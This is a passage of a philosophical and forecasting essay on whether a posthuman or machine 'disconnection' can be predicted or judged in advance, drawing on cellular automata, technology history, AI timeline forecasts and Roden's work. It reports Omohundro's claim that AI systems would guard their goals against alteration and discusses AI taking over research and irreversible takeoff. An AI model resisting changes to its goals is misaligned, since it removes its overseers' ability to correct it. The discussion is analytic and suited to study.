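The pattern keeps growing, and much of it looks random. Nobody has found a general shortcut for computing a distant row. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is, in effect, to work through each one. He conjectured that most rules with complex behaviour are irreducible, and that irreducible processes in nature explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

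But irreducibility only rules out shortcuts, so forecasts are still possible. Suppose someone colours in the rule 30 pattern by hand, one row a day. A laptop could produce row 1,000 in well under a second, nearly three years before the person reaches it. "Letting the process run its course" can mean running it on a computer, as weather forecasters do with a model of the atmosphere. Nobody can do this for a disconnection because nobody has a list of the rules that govern a technological society, or a full description of its present state.

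Humphreys adds that this sort of emergence can surprise people only once. After someone has run rule 30 from a single black cell, everyone can know the result. Likewise, people who had observed one disconnection could predict others from the same kinds of causes. How much this would help depends on the first case. People could learn a great deal, with little harm, from a small colony of independent machines on an asteroid, but if the first case ended human influence, nobody could use the lesson. And observing a disconnection that began with synthetic organisms might not help people much in predicting one that began with software.

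### Ignoring the details

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that forecasters seldom need every detail. They investigated whether a less detailed description of a complex automaton could be predictable even if the exact one wasn't.

Rule 146 is one of their examples. It makes a cell black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The result looks random. But if we group the cells in threes, and colour a group black only if all three of its cells are black, the groups follow rule 128. Running rule 146 for three steps and then grouping the cells gives exactly the same result as grouping them first and running rule 128 for one step. A solid black stretch 3,000 cells wide will therefore be 1,000 wide after 1,000 steps under rule 146, as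 it would under rule 128, whatever the surrounding cells do.

With the computing power they had in the early 2000s, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of this general kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They couldn't tell whether these 16 have no coarse versions or they hadn't searched far enough. The number of possible groupings grows extremely fast with block size, from 65,534 ways to reduce blocks of four cells to two colours (leaving out the two that give every block the same colour) to over four billion for blocks of five. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that computing power was the problem and argue that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

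This doesn't mean that 240 rules are predictable. Many of the 240 were simple to begin with, and a coarse version can be as complicated as the original. The best test is rule 110, which can imitate any computer and was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. Most of the coarse versions they found for it merge some states but keep its full complexity. The exceptions are trivial. In one, the pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the first row but never afterwards, so if we mark only the groups that show this pattern, we can correctly predict that the picture will be blank from the second row onwards, but this tells us almost nothing about rule 110. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) cites the result as though rule 110 had become a much simpler system that scientists can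 predict, which makes the result sound far more useful than it is.

The work proves that coarse-grained behaviour can be predictable when the details aren't, but not that it is usually predictable in ways people would care about. Ordinary physics provides more encouraging evidence. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Nobody can follow one molecule for more than a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the room are easy to predict.

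Which details are safe to ignore depends on the question. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the next place is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells (none, one or two) is enough to predict where the traffic jams will be. That forecast would satisfy a city planner, but not someone who wanted to know whether her husband was stuck in one of the jams. Bostrom's forecast of space colonisation has the same limitation, since it leaves open whether any humans survive.

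A harder problem for forecasters of a succession is that a small detail can change the large-scale outcome. The unusual paths of individual molecules average out because other molecules don't copy them, but people copy each other's inventions, so a single idea can change the rules that a coarse forecast relied on. This is how the growth of knowledge influences history in the first step of Popper's argument. Sometimes inventions do average out, as when thousands of small improvements kept the density of transistors doubling for decades. A forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that no single improvement will matter much more than the rest.

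### Inventions that people did and didn't foresee

Roden's own historical example is formal logic. The syntax of programming languages comes from work on formal languages by nineteenth-century mathematicians and philosophers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Roden argues that nobody at the time could have predicted the immense effects of such abstract research, and that we have no reason to think we can predict the effects of today's any better.

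He is surely right about the effects, but some people in that century foresaw more than he suggests. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, before Boole published anything on logic, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that such a machine might compose music. In 1886 the philosopher Charles Peirce explained in a letter how electrical switches could carry out logical operations. Forecasters could therefore have reached the idea of a computing machine much more easily by thinking about machines than by asking what Boole's algebra would lead to.

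Roden's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could go through today's research papers and pick out the ones that will contribute to a disconnection. It is a weaker reason to doubt an easier kind of forecast, about whether somebody will eventually achieve a given goal, such as building a factory that needs no people.

Spaceflight is a clear example of a forecast that started from a goal. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

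$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here Δv is the rocket's gain in speed, v_e is its exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. To reach orbit, a rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket must then weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when its tanks are empty, so about 88% of its launch mass has to be fuel and oxygen. Building such a rocket is difficult but not absurd, and anyone could have worked this out half a century before the first satellite in 1957.

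The equation did not describe what people would do in space. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke correctly predicted that satellites in high orbits would relay radio and television around the world. But he imagined them as space stations with crews, an error that would have misled anyone planning to work in orbit.

The fission bomb is the best case against Roden's premise about prototypes. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, though he imagined them exploding continuously for days. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained in a memorandum to the British government how a uranium bomb could work. They greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, that no shelter would be effective on a large scale, and that the best reply might be the threat to use one in return. Roden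 thinks people can't predict morally important characteristics of this sort for a disconnection, but Frisch and Peierls predicted them for the bomb five years before anyone had one.

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 was the first of its design ever detonated. The test in New Mexico three weeks earlier had used plutonium and a different mechanism. Roden could reply that the designers had other demonstrations to rely on, including a reactor that sustained a chain reaction in 1942. This is true, but it means that a demonstration of the main components can be enough for a prediction, and such a demonstration may come years before the finished technology.

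These examples are all successes, and many other confident forecasts were of things that never arrived. The examples show only that people can sometimes foresee an unprecedented invention, and that it helps to have a theory connecting the existing parts to the expected result.

The physicist Leo Szilard had part of such a theory in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He realised that if an element released more neutrons than it absorbed, the process would sustain itself and could release enormous amounts of energy. He didn't know which element would do this and at first suspected beryllium, but the condition was right, and he could use it to guide his search.

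Forecasters know a similar condition for machines, which stop needing people once each can build more than one good replacement without human help. Forecasters can test new technologies against this condition without knowing in advance which one will meet it. But Szilard could also predict roughly what would follow, because physicists already knew how much energy atomic nuclei contain. Forecasters can't infer from the condition for machines what the machines would do to the people around them.

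## How well forecasts and warning signs have worked

People might notice a succession coming even if nobody can name the technology that will bring it about. A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if a succession is near than if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a succession will begin within five years, and then sees a sign that is three times as likely if one will begin in that time as if it won't. Her estimate should rise to 25%. A sign that is equally likely either way should leave it at 10%, however dramatic the sign looks. The sign also has to come early enough for somebody to act on it.

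How much warning to expect depends partly on how often technologies jump far ahead of their previous trends.

### Jumps in the history of technology

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. It measured each jump by how many years early it came, relative to the earlier trend. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, a century of progress took five years, so the new record came 95 years early. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be an obvious departure from it.

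In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps that were each at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and 39 of these were large. Many of the jumps appeared in sparse or noisy data, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead in the speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic, and a superconductor found in 1987 was 140 years ahead in the temperature at which superconductivity occurs.

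On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which is about a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general may be lower. But the average includes many centuries in which little changed, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

People who worry about AI also watch many measures at once. If 50 unrelated measures each had a 1% chance of jumping within a decade, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would jump. A surprising result on some benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence than one on a measure that someone picked beforehand. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and error rates in image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress.

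Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the trends studied had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a warning sign of faster growth.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. But a hyperbola fitted the size of British warships better. This curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as do the ever-faster doublings in the growth model of an intelligence explosion. On that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve also predicted arbitrarily large ships in the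 late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but none could beat a ship across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace explains that the transatlantic speed record jumped because years of gradual gains in speed could not affect it until planes had enough range to cross.

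The missile is an even better example, because people could have predicted the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it starts very fast, at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. The previous record for the crossing was 288 knots. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have forecast that weapons would cross the Atlantic many times faster once rockets had the range, but they would have had to follow rockets before rockets could make the crossing.

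Some measures of AI progress also rise smoothly, while others jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, whose recent scores show no apparent jump. According to its September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra", the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 15 in its own model.

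ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to run every model. The model scored 99.9% the same day with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Much of an apparent leap in ability can therefore depend on the software used to run the model.

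A steady improvement can cause a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets 5% of steps wrong will complete the task 0.6% of the time. If its error rate then halves four times at a regular pace, its success rate will rise from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. Earlier halvings of the error rate, from 20% to 10% to 5%, would hardly have changed the success rate. An index that includes many tests looks smoother because models pass them at different times.

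A forecaster can predict such a jump by tracking the error rate instead of the score, just as she could track how many replacements a machine industry builds for itself. But she has to know the threshold. Physics determined the missile's speed, but nobody has a comparable figure for how good an AI must be to take over research.

### Scoring earlier forecasts

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence, a period that ended in 2023. His range for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended, and he stood by it in notes for a talk (Vinge, 2010).

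The years that have passed without a singularity still make his forecast less likely to come true. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to a date after 2030 and spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years of the range. With 22 of those years gone by the end of 2026, the chance of a singularity by 2030 should have dropped from 90% to about 58%, unless other evidence had raised it.

In 1993 Vinge also listed symptoms to watch for, including automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. These are weak signs, because they would be likely in any world with good software. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gave a more useful list of signs that the singularity wasn't coming. Ambitious software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers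 would stop improving chips even though physics allowed it. Demand for AI chips has instead grown enormously. That is evidence against a stall, but we would also see no stall if AI remained just a very useful tool.

More recent forecasts are easier to score. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, which describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

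The predictions in AI 2027 had mixed results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best result was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

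At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take 51 months. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and raised the score to between 70% and 90%. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the second left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench. The forecasters also scored their own predictions, and for the speed of research they compared one of their estimates with another. Even so, their forecasts are easier to check than most writing about the future.

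Kokotajlo had attracted attention with a 2021 forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises it as almost entirely right, apart from errors such as expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 (it happened in 2022) and expecting a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The record is impressive, but people noticed Kokotajlo partly because his forecast came true. *2025 in AI predictions* includes forecasts that did not, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

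Forecasters have erred in both directions. People who answered a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and of people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

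Individual forecasters have also erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but found that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no large jumps. He expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which now looks too low.

Even a perfect record on benchmarks wouldn't settle who is right about when human-level machines will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected such machines before 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts. But someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing could forecast them accurately and still expect human-level machines to arrive late.

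### Extrapolating time horizons

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks, mostly in software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(730/d) in two years. METR gave three values of d, depending on how far back the trend line starts:

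| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours, or under two working weeks |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours, or about six working weeks |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours, or about forty working weeks |

The three lines use the same recent data, though the longest one uses METR's older task set for the models before 2023. The forecasts differ mostly because the lines start in different years. The uncertainty about Opus 4.5 matters much less. METR's range for it went up to 729 minutes, and starting from that figure would make the fastest forecast only about three and a half months earlier.

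Forecasters need a reason beyond the charted data to prefer one starting year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster progress since 2024 is probably temporary. Companies have recently been spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but this can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a large share of their computing power. Progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as a result.

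The first results of 2026 favoured the fast line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher already thought that forecasts made a month earlier were much too conservative. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5, the fast line reaches 16 hours in April 2026 and the slow line reaches it in October.

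METR wrote in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. In May, it wrote in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three forecasts for late 2027 are far above that. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

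### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic that led several forecasters to change their predicted dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

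Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

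Others can't easily judge how far to follow them, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, and METR had access only because the company allowed it. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more surprised by the reaction than by the report, since the companies had been describing such a speedup for months.

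Mowshowitz also says outsiders could have missed it, because a chart of only publicly released models could be read as showing a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the line steeper throughout. People inside a company may therefore see a warning sign well before anyone else can.

The main counter-evidence comes from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks, because a computer must be able to mark them, and real work is messier.

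That is a serious objection to extrapolating METR's chart, but it doesn't refute the report on Anthropic. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and METR was measuring how fast models improve, not how long they can work unaided. AI could speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

Current forecasts seem to disagree by decades, but they are often about different events:

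| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 | None given |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | None given |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
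| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. Three months earlier, his date was late 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed things down.

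The institute's experts were forecasting a much more demanding event. By their definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so they could be right even if AI writes all the software by 2028. Their median estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 was also only 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

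Forecast dates for an automated coder depend heavily on coding uplift, which researchers can measure as the number of times faster engineers work with AI. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a simple model in which the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady pace until AI can work alone. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. With those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

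If today's uplift is only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the calculation gives autumn 2027. Staff may well overestimate their own speedup, so controlled trials in which some engineers work without AI would be better evidence than more surveys, especially if repeated. Kokotajlo's median estimates imply that uplift should rise from 2 to about 6 within a year, so a result near 2 in August 2027 would be strong evidence against his forecast.

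Another test is whether the speedup at Anthropic keeps growing. On the apple-picking model, a one-off gain should fade, while a feedback loop should keep the pace rising. METR would need to repeat its measurement there, and also at OpenAI and Google, to compare the results with Naam's data. Testing the experts' forecast for 2050 would mean looking beyond software, at whether AI was also starting to outperform lawyers, managers and teachers.

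Such results are easier to interpret if somebody has decided beforehand what would count as alarming. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The Random Archivist, a personal blog, reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated a model "High" on this scale in November 2026.

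The fivefold criterion would be a clear but late sign, because several months at that pace would produce more than a year of ordinary progress. A lower threshold would give more time but cause more arguments about whether anyone has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which takes days or hours. A warning sign that would be useful in a soft takeoff could be useless in a hard one. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, which is enough time for about five months' worth of development at twice the old pace of progress, or about two years' worth at ten times the old pace. In 1993, Vinge suspected that the trigger would surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

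## Whether a posthuman future can be judged in advance

Anyone who foresees a succession has to decide whether to hurry it, stop it or change its course, and that requires a view about which outcomes are better. Roden doubts that people can form such a view in advance, at least about the posthumans themselves. Posthumans might have experiences that nobody today can imagine, so nobody could tell whether their lives were worth living. They might not even experience themselves as having lives. In that case it might make no sense to ask whether things were going well for them, and the liberal ideal of letting people choose their own way of life would not apply to them.

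### The posthuman impasse

Roden calls the resulting problem the posthuman impasse. People whose technology may produce posthumans can "account" for them, by working out whether it would be good or bad to help create them, or "discount" them, by considering only what happens to humans and modestly enhanced humans. Accounting seems obligatory because so much is at stake and people would have caused the result, but it may be impossible if posthumans are strange enough. Discounting is possible but irresponsible. Roden first presented the impasse in 2010 as a problem for transhumanists, who recommend the technologies in question and so seem to have a duty to evaluate the posthumans that might result.

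Roden's example of a bad outcome comes from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious mind to keep up and grind inhabited planets into something more productive. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross decides what the agents are like, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them what those posthumans were like. He adds that we can't assume a world with only posthumans would be worse than one with only humans.

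The impasse prevents comparisons only between futures with different posthumans. If two futures contain the same posthumans, but in one of them everyone now alive dies in the transition, people can say which is worse without knowing anything about posthuman life.

The duty to account also applies only if people decide to go ahead with making posthumans. A doctor has to find out what a drug does before she gives it to patients, but not if she never gives it to anyone. Likewise, people who could be sure of never producing posthumans wouldn't need to evaluate them. Roden could answer that nobody can be sure of this, since research that looks harmless may help produce them. But this uncertainty is a reason to find out which research is dangerous, and it doesn't yet support making posthumans on purpose.

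### Making posthumans in order to judge them

Roden's solution is to make posthumans deliberately, or to become them. He argues that people may be better placed to evaluate posthumans after they have disconnected from human society. He concludes that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we also have an interest in bringing some about, where this is likely to help us understand them. In the abstract of the same paper, he makes the stronger claim that witnessing posthumans emerge is the *only* way to evaluate them.

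An interest in knowing something isn't always a good enough reason to find out. Epidemiologists have an interest in knowing how a new virus would spread through a city, but they don't release one to see. What matters is whether anybody could still act on the answer. Suppose posthumans are equally likely to turn out good, with a value of +100, or bad, with a value of −100. These numbers are invented, but they show where the benefit of finding out comes from:

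| Choice | If posthumans turn out good | If they turn out bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make them, with no way back | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Make them, and undo it at a cost of 10 if they turn out bad | +100 | −10 | +45 |

The whole benefit of the experiment comes from being able to undo a bad result. Without that ability, people learn the answer but on average gain nothing from it. If the bad result had a value of −1,000 instead, the experiment would be worth running only if the chance of undoing it was above about 91%.

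Roden's argument therefore supports reversible research much better than it supports creating posthumans. A disconnection is hard to reverse because a disconnected being can, by definition, carry on without people's help. Reversing it might also mean destroying beings whose lives matter.

Roden's 2010 paper makes the more modest proposal that people can understand the posthuman by taking part in its emergence "to a greater or less degree", such as by testing enhancements, making new kinds of art, and exploring possibilities in philosophy and fiction. A volunteer might spend an afternoon thinking in the shared virtual reality that Roden imagines as a replacement for language, and then describe it. This would be a sensible experiment, but it would reveal little about a population that had lost language altogether, because the easier an experiment is to reverse, the less it resembles a disconnection.

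In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a further problem with becoming posthuman in order to judge a posthuman future. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they can't explain what it is like to anyone still human. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you couldn't learn any other way, and it would also change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child is often like this. In such cases, people can't choose by imagining how much they would enjoy each outcome. She suggests they can choose based on whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like.

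Her suggestion resembles Roden's, but it works less well for a whole society. Prospective parents can learn a lot from the millions of people who have had children, though not exactly what it will be like for them, but the first posthumans would have no predecessors to learn from. A person who becomes a vampire out of curiosity also affects her neighbours, who haven't agreed to it.

The vampires' enthusiasm is also poor evidence, because the change might have made them enthusiastic whether or not it was good for them. Roden recognises a political version of this problem in his 2018 paper. People can't deliberate fully about becoming posthuman without starting to change who is deliberating. A vote on whether to create posthumans would leave out the beings it affects most unless some posthumans already existed, and by then somebody would have made the decision.

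### Precaution

The obvious objection to Roden's way out is that a disconnection could go terribly wrong. Roden frames this with the precautionary principle, which puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something potentially very harmful than on people who want to prevent it. He also holds that nobody can infer the important effects of a disconnection before it happens. So nobody could prove beforehand that one would be safe, and the principle would make it wrong to create posthumans in order to evaluate them.

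He replies that the principle comes in stricter and milder versions. A version strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects can't guide anyone, because it would forbid nearly all decisions about technology, including decisions to give one up. People depend on technical systems for food and medicine, so abandoning them could be as disastrous as anything the systems might cause.

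A milder version would require reasonable evidence of possible harm before anybody takes precautions. People could then flag activities that seemed likely to lead to a bad disconnection. But Roden thinks such evidence will arrive only when a disconnection is already close. He concludes that people have to put themselves in a position to recognise the danger, and that trying to help posthumans emerge is therefore compatible with reasonable precaution.

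His reply to the strict version is convincing, but it doesn't cover every version in between. A rule might apply only to projects that risk catastrophic and irreversible harm and that people could abandon without much loss. Such a rule could forbid a self-sufficient machine industry while still allowing farming and hospitals.

The reply to the milder version supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. If the evidence will come late, people need to approach slowly, watch carefully and keep the ability to stop, rather than go through with the succession to get that evidence. This is a form of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

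Some evidence is also available earlier than Roden allows. A project that aims to remove the last human tasks from a machine's upkeep is worth flagging from the start. People couldn't tell from this aim whether the machines' existence would be good or bad, but they could tell that a mistake would be hard to correct.

### Agents that can alter any part of themselves

Roden's solution assumes that people could understand posthumans once they had some to study. His later work, *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, gives a reason to doubt this. It calls an agent "hyperplastic" if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its ability to make more changes. Roden imagines such an agent associating the taste of milk with unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to get rid of the memories, but the hyperplastic agent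 finds the pathways that link them to the taste and cuts them. It could alter its beliefs and values in the same way.

Roden argues that the concepts of belief and desire would be useless for describing such an agent. He relies on the anti-reductionist premise that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. He models this on Donald Davidson's "anomalous monism", the view that every mental event is also a physical event but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. If Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin, physical laws cover what happened in her brain, but those laws aren't stated in terms of beliefs or murder. Davidson rules out strict connecting laws because we work out what people believe by making the best overall sense of them and may always have to revise one attributed belief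 in light of the others, whereas physics has no such requirement.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A hyperplastic agent plans changes to its own physical structure.
2. No laws tell it what it will believe or want after a change.
3. Rules of thumb from earlier changes won't help, because they are reliable only while its basic design stays much the same.
4. So it can't use beliefs and desires to plan its changes or to predict its own behaviour. It can't even assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, since its next change might delete the belief.
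5. For the same reason, nobody else can use beliefs and desires to predict it, including humans.

Roden assumes the premise without defending it at length, and he acknowledges that reductionists could propose a kind of reduction that needs no laws linking mental and physical descriptions. But the premise isn't eccentric, because someone can believe that everything is physical and still deny that psychology reduces to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that reductionism is logically independent of the view that everything is physical.

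According to *Beyond Reduction* (2010), philosophers of science have largely stopped thinking that reductions are widespread in the natural sciences, or that a science needs one to be legitimate. This makes the premise more plausible but the conclusion less plausible. If many sciences make good predictions without reducing to physics, psychology might too. Davidson's claim is stronger than a denial of reduction, but it still rules out only *strict* laws, so the argument depends heavily on the third step, about rules of thumb.

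That step doesn't follow, because an agent that can change itself may not do so. Roden took the idea of the hyperplastic from Steve Omohundro's 2008 essay on the basic drives of AI systems, in which Omohundro argues that such systems would tend to protect their goals from alteration. If a hyperplastic agent mostly left its goals alone, ordinary psychology could describe it well for long periods.

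Roden could reply that the agent wouldn't know whether a change to some other part of itself had left its goals intact. But the agent could copy itself, alter the copy, and watch what the copy said and did for a week. Davidson accepts that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. So if the agent made exactly the same change to itself, it should end up with the copy's beliefs, apart from any that depend on its own history and surroundings. It would have to repeat the test for each new change, but it wouldn't need any laws. It would also still have a use for the concepts of belief and desire.

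The argument is therefore strongest for agents that rewrite themselves so deeply and so often that no test could keep up with the changes. Roden calls such hyperplasticity an "ideal limit" and says that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. He uses the concept to warn that human ideas of agency may not apply far beyond human circumstances, and for that purpose hyperplasticity only has to be conceivable.

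### Whether Roden contradicts himself

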